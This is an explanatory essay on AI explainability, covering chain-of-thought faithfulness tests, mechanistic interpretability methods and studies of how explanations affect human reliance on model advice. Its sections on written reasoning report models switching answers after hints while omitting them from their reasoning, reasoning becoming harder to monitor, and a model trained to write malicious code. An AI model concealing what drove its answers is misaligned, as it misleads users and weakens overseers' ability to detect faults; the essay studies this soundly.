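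One hypothesis to test comes from the pneumonia model, whose age curve has a small jump at 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that many patients had retired at about 65, which may have changed how active they were, what insurance they had and how soon they saw a doctor. The jump could also be an accident of these data. Fitting the model to another sample of patients would show whether the jump persists. If it does, researchers would still have to compare patients of the same age who had and hadn't retired to test the retirement explanation.

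## Both kinds of explanation in large language models

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the lender replaces its rule with such a model, enters K's application as ordinary text and asks for a decision with reasons. The model outputs a refusal and a paragraph about K's missed payments.

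A system-level explanation would have to cover any text a user might enter. The toy lender had eight possible inputs, while a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible inputs that are just two tokens long. However, the output now includes the paragraph of reasons, which looks like a case-level explanation.

### The model's own written reasoning

Developers train many recent models to write a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. This passage is more text from the same network, and it may leave out things that affected the answer. Swartout's system, by contrast, answered "why?" from a record of how the program had been put together.

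In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens by planting an influence themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports their results and repeats the test on other models. It works like this:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Give it the same question with a hint that favours a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it.
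3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation was not evidence that it was complete. In another experiment, training increased a model's use of hints, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

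Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer, and collected 10,276 switches. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, but it varied from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| What the hint claimed | Switches acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
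| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

These rates are much higher than the earlier ones, but they don't show that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% here and 39% before, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model. The rates also depend on how acknowledgment is judged. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate was 68.3% with a single language model as judge and 98.9% with a combination of keyword rules and three other judges.

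K would probably see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognize the influence and then suppress it. That seems to go beyond the evidence, because a final answer that gives little more than a letter would also score zero.

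*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the hint test. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the written steps may have led to the answer even if something else also influenced it. Lanham and colleagues ran a different test on Claude models, in which they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. According to Young, they found that the effect on the answer varied a lot by task.

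So the 25% isn't the share of reasoning that is true. But the objection wouldn't help K much. If the lender's model counted both K's missed payments and K's surname, a paragraph that mentioned only the payments could be accurate and still leave out the surname, which K most needed to know about.

A model's written reasoning can help people supervise it even when the reasoning is incomplete, because it may still contain signs of bad behaviour. However, developers can't rely on this. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

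### Tracing one output through the network

Researchers can also study the computation itself, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the field's explanations to be causal and falsifiable. An account of what a network did should therefore predict what will happen when someone interferes with the network.

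A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and each of its many layers reads this list and adds to it. A typical layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block of artificial neurons, which processes it further. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

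Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the neuron blocks with a substitute that is easier to read. Their substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, has millions of "features", of which only a few are active at any token. If $x^{\ell}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$, the transcoder calculates

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

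Here $a^{\ell}$ contains the strengths of the features, and JumpReLU sets weak ones to zero. The second formula adds up the contributions of the features in this layer and all earlier layers. Training makes the total $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ as close as possible to the real output of the neuron block, while a penalty on active features keeps their number small.

The result is a surrogate, like those in the last section, but it imitates the inside of the model as well as its outputs. The largest surrogate of a small 18-layer language model produced the same most likely next token as the original for 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure.

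A surrogate that is wrong half the time can't explain much, so Ameisen and colleagues adapt it to each prompt. They take these steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and keep its attention patterns fixed.
2. Measure the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and add it back as a correction.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying the first feature's strength by the weight of the connection between them.
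4. Remove the features and connections that hardly affect the output.
5. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones together.

The result is an attribution graph. One prompt contained the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for writing their first letter in the right position, and these features lead to "DAG".

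After the corrections, the adapted surrogate gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the corrections are chosen to make the outputs match. Adding "except K" to the surrogate "approve anyone with a steady income" would likewise make it match the toy lender perfectly, but K still wouldn't know the reason for the decision. The corrections in an attribution graph have the same weakness, because nothing in the graph explains where they came from.

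Intervening in the original model gives better evidence. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one feature and measured the effect on others, the graph's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the results. Making the same change to the surrogate and the original also had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged over further layers. The graphs therefore seem good enough for forming hypotheses about what happened, as long as somebody then tests those hypotheses.

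The Anthropic researchers estimate that their graphs gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One failure involved a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified it as correct. That step happened in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. In another case, the model refused a request for malware that someone had disguised with scrambled spelling. Nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error correction, so it couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

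Even a good graph explains only one output. It shows how information moved given that prompt's attention patterns, and it leaves out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that known names switch off. To explain why a model invents facts about an unknown person, a researcher has to know why those features were inactive.

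Graphs are also hard to combine. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active in all twelve, but found none. Graphs for the same behaviour can therefore contain different features, and researchers have to decide by hand which ones belong together. Anthropic released its tools for use on other people's models in 2025, and said in its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output.

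### Features and circuits across all prompts

A system-level account needs a list of the model's features and a description of how they interact. The usual way to get the list is a sparse autoencoder. It resembles the transcoder, but it reconstructs the activations at one point in the network instead of predicting what the next block will do with them. Researchers collect activations $x$ from a large amount of text and train a simple network to minimize

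$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i, \qquad a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using too many features. Researchers, or another language model, then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers at the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the researchers had found about 3% at most.

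Reconstruction is also imperfect. On the small model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder had 10 million features and a normalized error of 11.5%, where zero would be a perfect copy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. Even with an error of 11.5%, the small model's transcoder matched the original model's next token only half the time.

Even perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that an autoencoder had found the features the network uses, because different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations. Suppose a network represents a steady income as the numbers (1, 0) and a long residence as (0, 1), so an applicant with both gives (1, 1). An autoencoder could reconstruct this from two features, each with a strength of 1, or from a single feature that points halfway between them, with a strength of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are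 exact, but the penalty on total strength is 2 for the first and about 1.41 for the second. If many applicants have both, training will favour the combined feature, which a researcher might label "settled applicant". The network may not represent that concept and may instead use income and residence separately.

Researchers have found that as an autoencoder or transcoder gets larger, a general feature can split into several narrower ones. A specific feature can also replace a general one in some cases, so that the general feature represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". The list of features therefore depends partly on how many the researcher allowed.

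Nobody has a correct list of a real model's features to compare with those an autoencoder finds, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data made from features they had chosen themselves (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). The autoencoders recovered only 9% of these features. Recovery might be easier or harder in a real network, but the result makes it difficult to assume that the features autoencoders find were already parts of the model.

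Once researchers have the features, they can look for circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a task. To explain the whole model, they study the connections that exist regardless of the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these hard to understand. Superposition creates many connections that have little to do with the model's real behaviour, and the calculation of the connections ignores interactions that pass through attention.

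They had more success with adding two numbers from 0 to 99, where they could test all 10,000 problems. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several rough methods in parallel. Some features respond to the approximate size of the numbers, while another responds to the final digits 6 and 9 and promotes answers that end in 5. Together they produce 95. This is a system-level explanation, but only for two-digit addition. Even here, the researchers often mislabeled features when they looked only at ordinary text. They mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for one that represented any sum ending in 5, and noticed the mistake only because they could check every sum, whereas nobody can check every possible reason for refusing a request.

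### Representations that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which makes a broader claim about how language models are organized. They looked for internal representations that tend to make a model write a particular word, immediately or later, rather than trying to list every feature.

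Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations $h$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at that token and all later ones. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The lens multiplies the activations for one prompt by $J_\ell$ and then applies the step the model uses to choose its next token, which gives a ranked list of words. The same lens produces a separate list for each prompt, describing that one case.

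In one prompt, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the list at the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such replacements produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

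Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. They compare the small set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information consciously accessible in the brain, but take no position on whether models have experiences. About 25 of these word directions are typically active at once. They account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, and the model uses them for reporting and reasoning mainly in the middle layers.

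The best evidence for the division comes from tests that use the same information in two ways. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

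A wider test removed the ten strongest word directions at each token over a range of layers. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero, while scores for judging sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This suggests that the model was relying on the written steps, which also supports taking written reasoning seriously.

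These results describe the model as a whole better than any collection of graphs for single prompts, but they show how the work is divided, not what the model will do. The lens is also easy to misread, because a word can appear in its lists without affecting the output. "Spanish" appeared while the model continued the passage, yet replacing it did not change the continuation. If "unstable" appeared while the lender's model processed K's recent move, only a replacement test would show whether it had affected the decision.

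An automatic influence may not appear in the lens's lists. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lists until someone asked for the character count. A habit of marking down certain surnames might not appear either. Gurnee and colleagues also call the lens approximate and incomplete, partly because its basic version only finds concepts that correspond to a single token.

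### How much understanding is possible

Amodei thinks developers need to see inside models because testing them from outside isn't enough. Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so they can't predict all of it. Asking a model questions is an unreliable way to find out whether it might deceive people. He wants something like an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of faults, including ones nobody had thought to test for. He expected this within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

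His main practical evidence was an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Gurnee and colleagues have since added to this evidence by applying their lens to a model trained to write malicious code. The words it listed included "secretly" and "trick".

In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that trying to explain models through their internal mechanisms is probably a mistake. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect a large network to break down into mechanisms that people can follow. A modern model's weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what they do, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job. A short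 explanation will therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also point to the field's record, which includes the saliency maps that hardly changed when experimenters randomized parts of the network. Another example is a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

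The argument about compression gives convincing reason to doubt that an account of a model can be both short and complete. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's scan, since a doctor can find a tumour without being able to summarize the brain. But the scan would have to work in unusual cases, such as the scrambled malware request. The graph for that request consisted mostly of corrections in the places where a safety team would have wanted to look.

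Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer working with patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can identify and then strengthen or suppress without tracing every step. The Jacobian lens is arguably closer to this approach than to a complete map of circuits, even though it comes from Amodei's company. But rare cases are still a problem for Hendrycks and Hiscott's approach, because a pattern that usually accompanies honesty may fail in the same unusual situations as a circuit.

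Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after the autoencoders did worse than a linear probe on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. A linear probe is just a weighted sum of the activations, fitted to labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple methods could match autoencoders at tasks such as spotting spurious correlations, though they don't rule out other uses. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they suggest that a lower reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an autoencoder is.

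By December 2025, the DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on "proxy tasks", tests they can run on today's models. They should start with the simplest methods, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and develop new ones only when those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, defended the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He drew on work at Anthropic in which the simple method of adding a chosen direction to a model's activations had worked better than complex ones. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

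Some researchers think this gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability always has to beat simpler methods on a score, only work that raises the score will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A comment on the DeepMind post similarly argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Kästner and Crook also defend the larger aim in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), arguing that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole.

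The DeepMind approach seems clearly better for a fault that somebody can already name. A probe for harmful intent takes little compute, and anyone can measure how often it is right. But the researchers in the pneumonia study were worried about rules they hadn't thought to look for, and a proxy task doesn't address that worry. The exercise with the planted fault comes closer to addressing it, because the searchers knew there was a fault but not what it was.

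## What explanations change for the people who use them

Across a large number of experiments, explanations have on average given people only a small benefit in deciding whether to follow a model's output. A loan officer who sees the output, for example, still has to make that decision, and a faithful explanation ought to help by showing what the output was based on.

### How studies measure reliance

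Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is overruling right advice. To measure how explanations affect reliance, researchers choose cases with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong. They show the cases and the model's advice to two groups of people, give explanations to only one group, and count how often each group follows right and wrong advice.

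Suppose two groups of loan officers each decide on 100 applications, and the model is right about 80 of them.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 60 | 8 | 72 |
| Advice with explanations | 68 | 16 | 72 |
| Always following the model | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The officers with explanations followed the model 84 times, compared with 68 for the officers without them. They followed it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, gaining eight correct decisions and losing eight, so they were no more accurate overall. Both groups did worse than the model would have done alone.

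Agreeing with the model isn't quite the same as relying on it, because the model hasn't influenced an officer who would have refused K anyway. Some researchers therefore ask people for a judgement before showing them the advice, then count how many change their minds. Others count any agreement with wrong advice as over-reliance, as *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) does.

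### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. To compare different tasks, it divided each difference in average accuracy by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. People who received advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who received no help, but only 0.09 better than people who received advice without explanations. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the advice. A difference of 0.09 would put the average person with explanations ahead of about 54% of those who received only advice.

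Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from flaws such as unclear randomisation and selective reporting. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, and the gain of 0.05 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The form of the explanation made no clear difference either. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Differences sometimes appear in single experiments, though. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment on predicting people's incomes in which examples improved accuracy when the model was right, while feature-based explanations tended to increase over-reliance when it was wrong.

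A second meta-analysis uses a stricter comparison. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had collected in 2024. They compared the person and the model working together with whichever of the two did better alone:

$$\text{synergy} = \frac{\text{together} - \max(\text{person alone},\ \text{model alone})}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

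In studies that gave people explanations but never told them the right answers, synergy was −0.31, so the person and the model together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. This is compatible with Haag's result. For example, if the officers in the table would have made 65 correct decisions without the model, its advice helped them, but they still made fewer correct decisions than the model's 80.

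In studies that provided both explanations and the right answer after each case, synergy was +0.30, though the uncertainty interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations direct people's attention to the features that matter, and people then learn from feedback which kinds of case the model gets wrong. That is plausible, but only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none varied it experimentally. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks.

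### Seeing the whole model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiments on system-level explanation. Across several experiments, about 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model simple enough to read in full. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw its weights, and others saw only its predictions.

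People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely, and people who saw a model's weights were worse at noticing its large mistakes. For example, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The weights show why, since a linear model adds the same amount for each bathroom however few bedrooms there are. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers overloaded people, who then paid less attention to the apartment.

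Predicting a model's output is therefore different from recognising when the model is wrong, and an officer who has memorised the toy lender's rule may only be able to predict.

Professionals can also struggle with summaries of a whole model. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists using GAM curves and charts of Shapley values for a model that predicted income. They had planted common faults in the data, such as missing ages filled in with the average age. They observed and interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Some explained away odd-looking results instead of investigating them. The study shows that people whose job is to look for faults may miss one that is plainly visible in a curve, but it had no comparison group working without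 charts, so it can't show that the charts made anyone's judgement worse.

Explanations helped most participants in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup test choose between two models, but judging a single prediction is a different task and may be harder.

### Explaining one piece of advice

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by one of three kinds of explanation written by a language model, one labelled "extreme persuasion". People relied on the predictions more when they came with explanations, but their decisions were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, as with the second group of loan officers in the table. People took much longer to decide in the extreme persuasion condition, so they probably read the advice before accepting it.

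Bansal, Wu and colleagues had reported the pattern five years earlier in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). They pointed out that previous experiments, which had found that explanations improved people's decisions, used a model that was more accurate than the people. Anything that made people follow the model more would therefore have raised their accuracy, including an explanation with no useful content.

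Bansal and colleagues therefore used models about as accurate as their participants. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test. People with the model's advice did better than people or the model alone, but adding explanations didn't increase this advantage. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. This greater acceptance could also account for some of the small average gain that Haag found, because he couldn't adjust for how accurate the models were.

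Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a similar test, randomising 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each clinician was to see two cases without advice and six with advice, which came from a standard model in three cases and a deliberately biased one in the other three. One of the biases was to rate pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw an image marking the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model.

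Without advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points:

| | Advice only | Advice with image explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations were supposed to help clinicians notice the bias. Accuracy improved by about 2 points with them, but the uncertainty interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the improvement could be chance. Even with explanations, clinicians given biased advice were much less accurate than they had been on their own. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A mark on an X-ray shows which part of the image influenced the model's output, and a clinician might have to work out from it that the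 model was responding to the patient's age.

Despite these results, such models could still help clinicians. On the trial's figures, explained advice would raise their average accuracy as long as fewer than about a third of cases resembled the biased ones. The limit for advice without explanations would be about a fifth. Both limits are rough because the estimates behind them have wide margins of error.

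Cau and Spano tried to compare case-level and system-level explanations directly by reanalysing two experiments in which 242 people recruited online decided on loan applications or job candidates. Everyone saw a prediction and the model's stated confidence. Some also saw how much each feature had contributed to that prediction, and others saw what they call a "model-centric" explanation. When the prediction was right, people shown feature contributions had 1.46 times the odds of deciding correctly. High stated confidence had a larger effect, nearly tripling the odds.

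This is weaker evidence about the two levels than it seems. In the loan experiment, which had 146 of the 242 participants, the "model-centric" explanations came from a method called Anchors. Anchors gives a rule that is enough to determine the model's output for one case, much like a local sufficient reason, so those participants were comparing two case-level explanations.

When the prediction was wrong and the model's confidence was low, the effect of feature contributions depended on the person. They reduced the copying of wrong advice from about 28% to 11% among people who don't particularly enjoy effortful thinking, but raised it from 17% to about 24% among those who do. This finding rests on only 133 decisions, and the percentages are hard to reconcile with Cau and Spano's regression table, whose baseline implies that people copied wrong advice about four times in five. A bank would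 be unwise to match explanations to its officers' personalities on this evidence.

### When an explanation makes errors easier to catch

The clearest contrary result comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain and often decide that checking isn't worth it, so mental bias alone doesn't explain why people follow wrong advice.

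Five experiments tested this by asking 731 people to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Checking a suggested exit in a hard maze takes a while, and people often accepted the suggestion without doing so. Over-reliance fell when the AI also highlighted its route, which let people follow the line and see whether it went through a wall. The highlighting made little difference in easy mazes, where people could quickly find the exit themselves. Explanations that took more effort to check also helped less, and paying people more for correct answers reduced over-reliance.

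Drawing on such results, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most decision tasks don't allow this however good the explanation is. A route through a maze lets people verify that the exit is correct. K's Shapley values describe how the lender reached its refusal, but even a perfect description wouldn't show whether K would repay.

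This seems to account for most of the difference between the studies, but explanations can still help with decisions like K's. If a clerk has mixed up two files, an explanation that mentions missed payments gives the officer a fact to check with K's bank. An explanation helps much less when all the facts are right and the rule is wrong about people like K.

The explanation also has to be true to the model. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) asked people to review videos and answer queries with the help of a system that recognises activities in videos. Some people saw accurate explanations, some inaccurate ones, and some none. Those with inaccurate explanations performed worse than both other groups and agreed with the system less often. Bad explanations can therefore cause under-reliance, if people reject sound advice because the explanation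 makes no sense.

### Trust and correct decisions

Many studies measure whether explanations make people trust a model more, usually by asking them to rate statements such as "I am confident in the tool". A higher rating is an improvement only if the added trust is warranted. An officer who trusts the toy lender more after reading an explanation may be right to do so if the lender is usually correct, but a similar explanation from a lender that is often wrong might reassure the officer just as much.

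Explanations don't reliably raise trust either. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, which means that differences in explainability accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. The results varied considerably between studies. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review which found that explanations could raise clinicians' trust when they were clear and clinically relevant, but could have no effect or lower it when they were confusing or didn't suit the task.

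Lower trust can be the right result, even though it would count as a failure on a trust questionnaire. If K's officer reads that the lender refused K because of a recent move, but knows that K moved to take a better job and overrules the refusal, the explanation may have improved the decision by lowering the officer's trust in the output.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, found that trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. That is a much better result for decisions than Haag's average would suggest, but the two reviews measure different things. Many of the imaging studies compared clinicians' accuracy before and after they received help, which could include the model's prediction as well as its explanation. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%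 when clinicians received both, so some or all of the gain may have come from the prediction. Counting studies that report an improvement also gives a gain of 2 points the same weight as a gain of 20.

### From crowd workers to professionals

Most of these experiments are short and artificial. In the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people typically took part in one session, had no practice and decided on about 30 cases. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent work on reliance, argues that researchers largely overlook realistic decision-making. A crowd worker who earns a few pence for each correct answer has little reason to spend five minutes checking an explanation, whereas a doctor or a loan officer has more at stake and knows more about the subject.

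The evidence is mixed on whether professionals do better. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study became less accurate when the advice was biased, and the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study misread the kind of chart made for their profession. Nourani and colleagues cite an experiment by Schaffer and others in which explanations were more helpful to people who knew the task less well, while those who knew it better became too willing to accept the system's advice. They also cite a study of a clinical decision-support system in which detailed explanations increased trust but could lead to over-reliance, while less detailed ones made people rely on themselves.

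Professionals may also see model errors much less often than study participants do. Cau and Spano's loan model was right on about 83% of test cases, but their experiment balanced right and wrong predictions to get enough of each. At 83% accuracy, a loan officer would see about one wrong prediction in six. Following the model would usually be right, and the officer might gradually stop checking. Over-reliance could then be worse in a bank than in the laboratory, even if the officer is more capable than the average participant. Jabbour and colleagues' trial has a similar limitation, since a biased model gave the advice in half of the cases that included advice. Its clinicians also worked from written cases, whereas on a ward they could have examined the patient again or ordered another test.

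Experience might make up for some of this if people learn how their decisions turn out. A hospital often finds out within days whether a diagnosis was right, but a lender may wait years for a default and sees repayment only from the people it approved. If the toy lender is wrong about K, the officer won't learn this from any later record, because K never received a loan to repay.

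## The argument that tested accuracy is enough

If explanations rarely help people decide when to follow a model, people might do better to ignore them and check how often the model is right. Most defences of this view are about medicine, where a wrong prediction can kill a patient and doctors often don't know why their treatments work.

### Prediction as a rival to explanation

The statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 paper *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* describes nature as a box that turns inputs into outcomes. By his estimate, about 98% of statisticians assume a simple form for what happens in the box, such as a weighted sum plus noise, then estimate the weights from data and interpret them as facts about nature. The other 2% treat the inside of the box as unknown, look for any function that predicts the outcomes, and judge it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman sided with the minority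 because he thought the majority had drawn many questionable conclusions from models that predicted badly.

Breiman also thought that accuracy and interpretability usually conflict. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He still wanted to learn about nature, and he argued that an accurate model contains better information about it than an inaccurate one, even if extracting that information takes extra tools.

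Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the case for accuracy bluntly in a tweet of 20 February 2020, quoted in *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*. He imagined a cancer patient choosing between an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%, and asked whether the patient would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he also points out that people can read a handwritten number without being able to explain how.

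Out of 1,000 patients, the AI surgeon would cure 100 more than the human. The researcher Kate Crawford asked in reply about the 10% it doesn't cure. Perhaps its training data contained too many white men, and it does worse for everybody else. Suppose one group makes up four-fifths of patients, and the AI cures 95% of that group but only 70% of the rest. Its overall rate is still 90%, but patients in the smaller group would be better off with a human who cures 80% of each group. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* ("A misleading dichotomy and an ethical paradox") likewise says that which surgeon to prefer in Hinton's example depends on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is.

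A hospital could find the gap by counting cures in each group separately, so the gap is a good reason to ask for more than one number but not much of a reason to ask for an explanation.

Hinton's example also relies on a known cure rate, which developers rarely have. They usually test a medical model by measuring how well its outputs match a set of labels, not what happens to patients. A model could read scans more accurately than any radiologist and still cure nobody if doctors ignored it or had no treatment to offer.

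### London's argument

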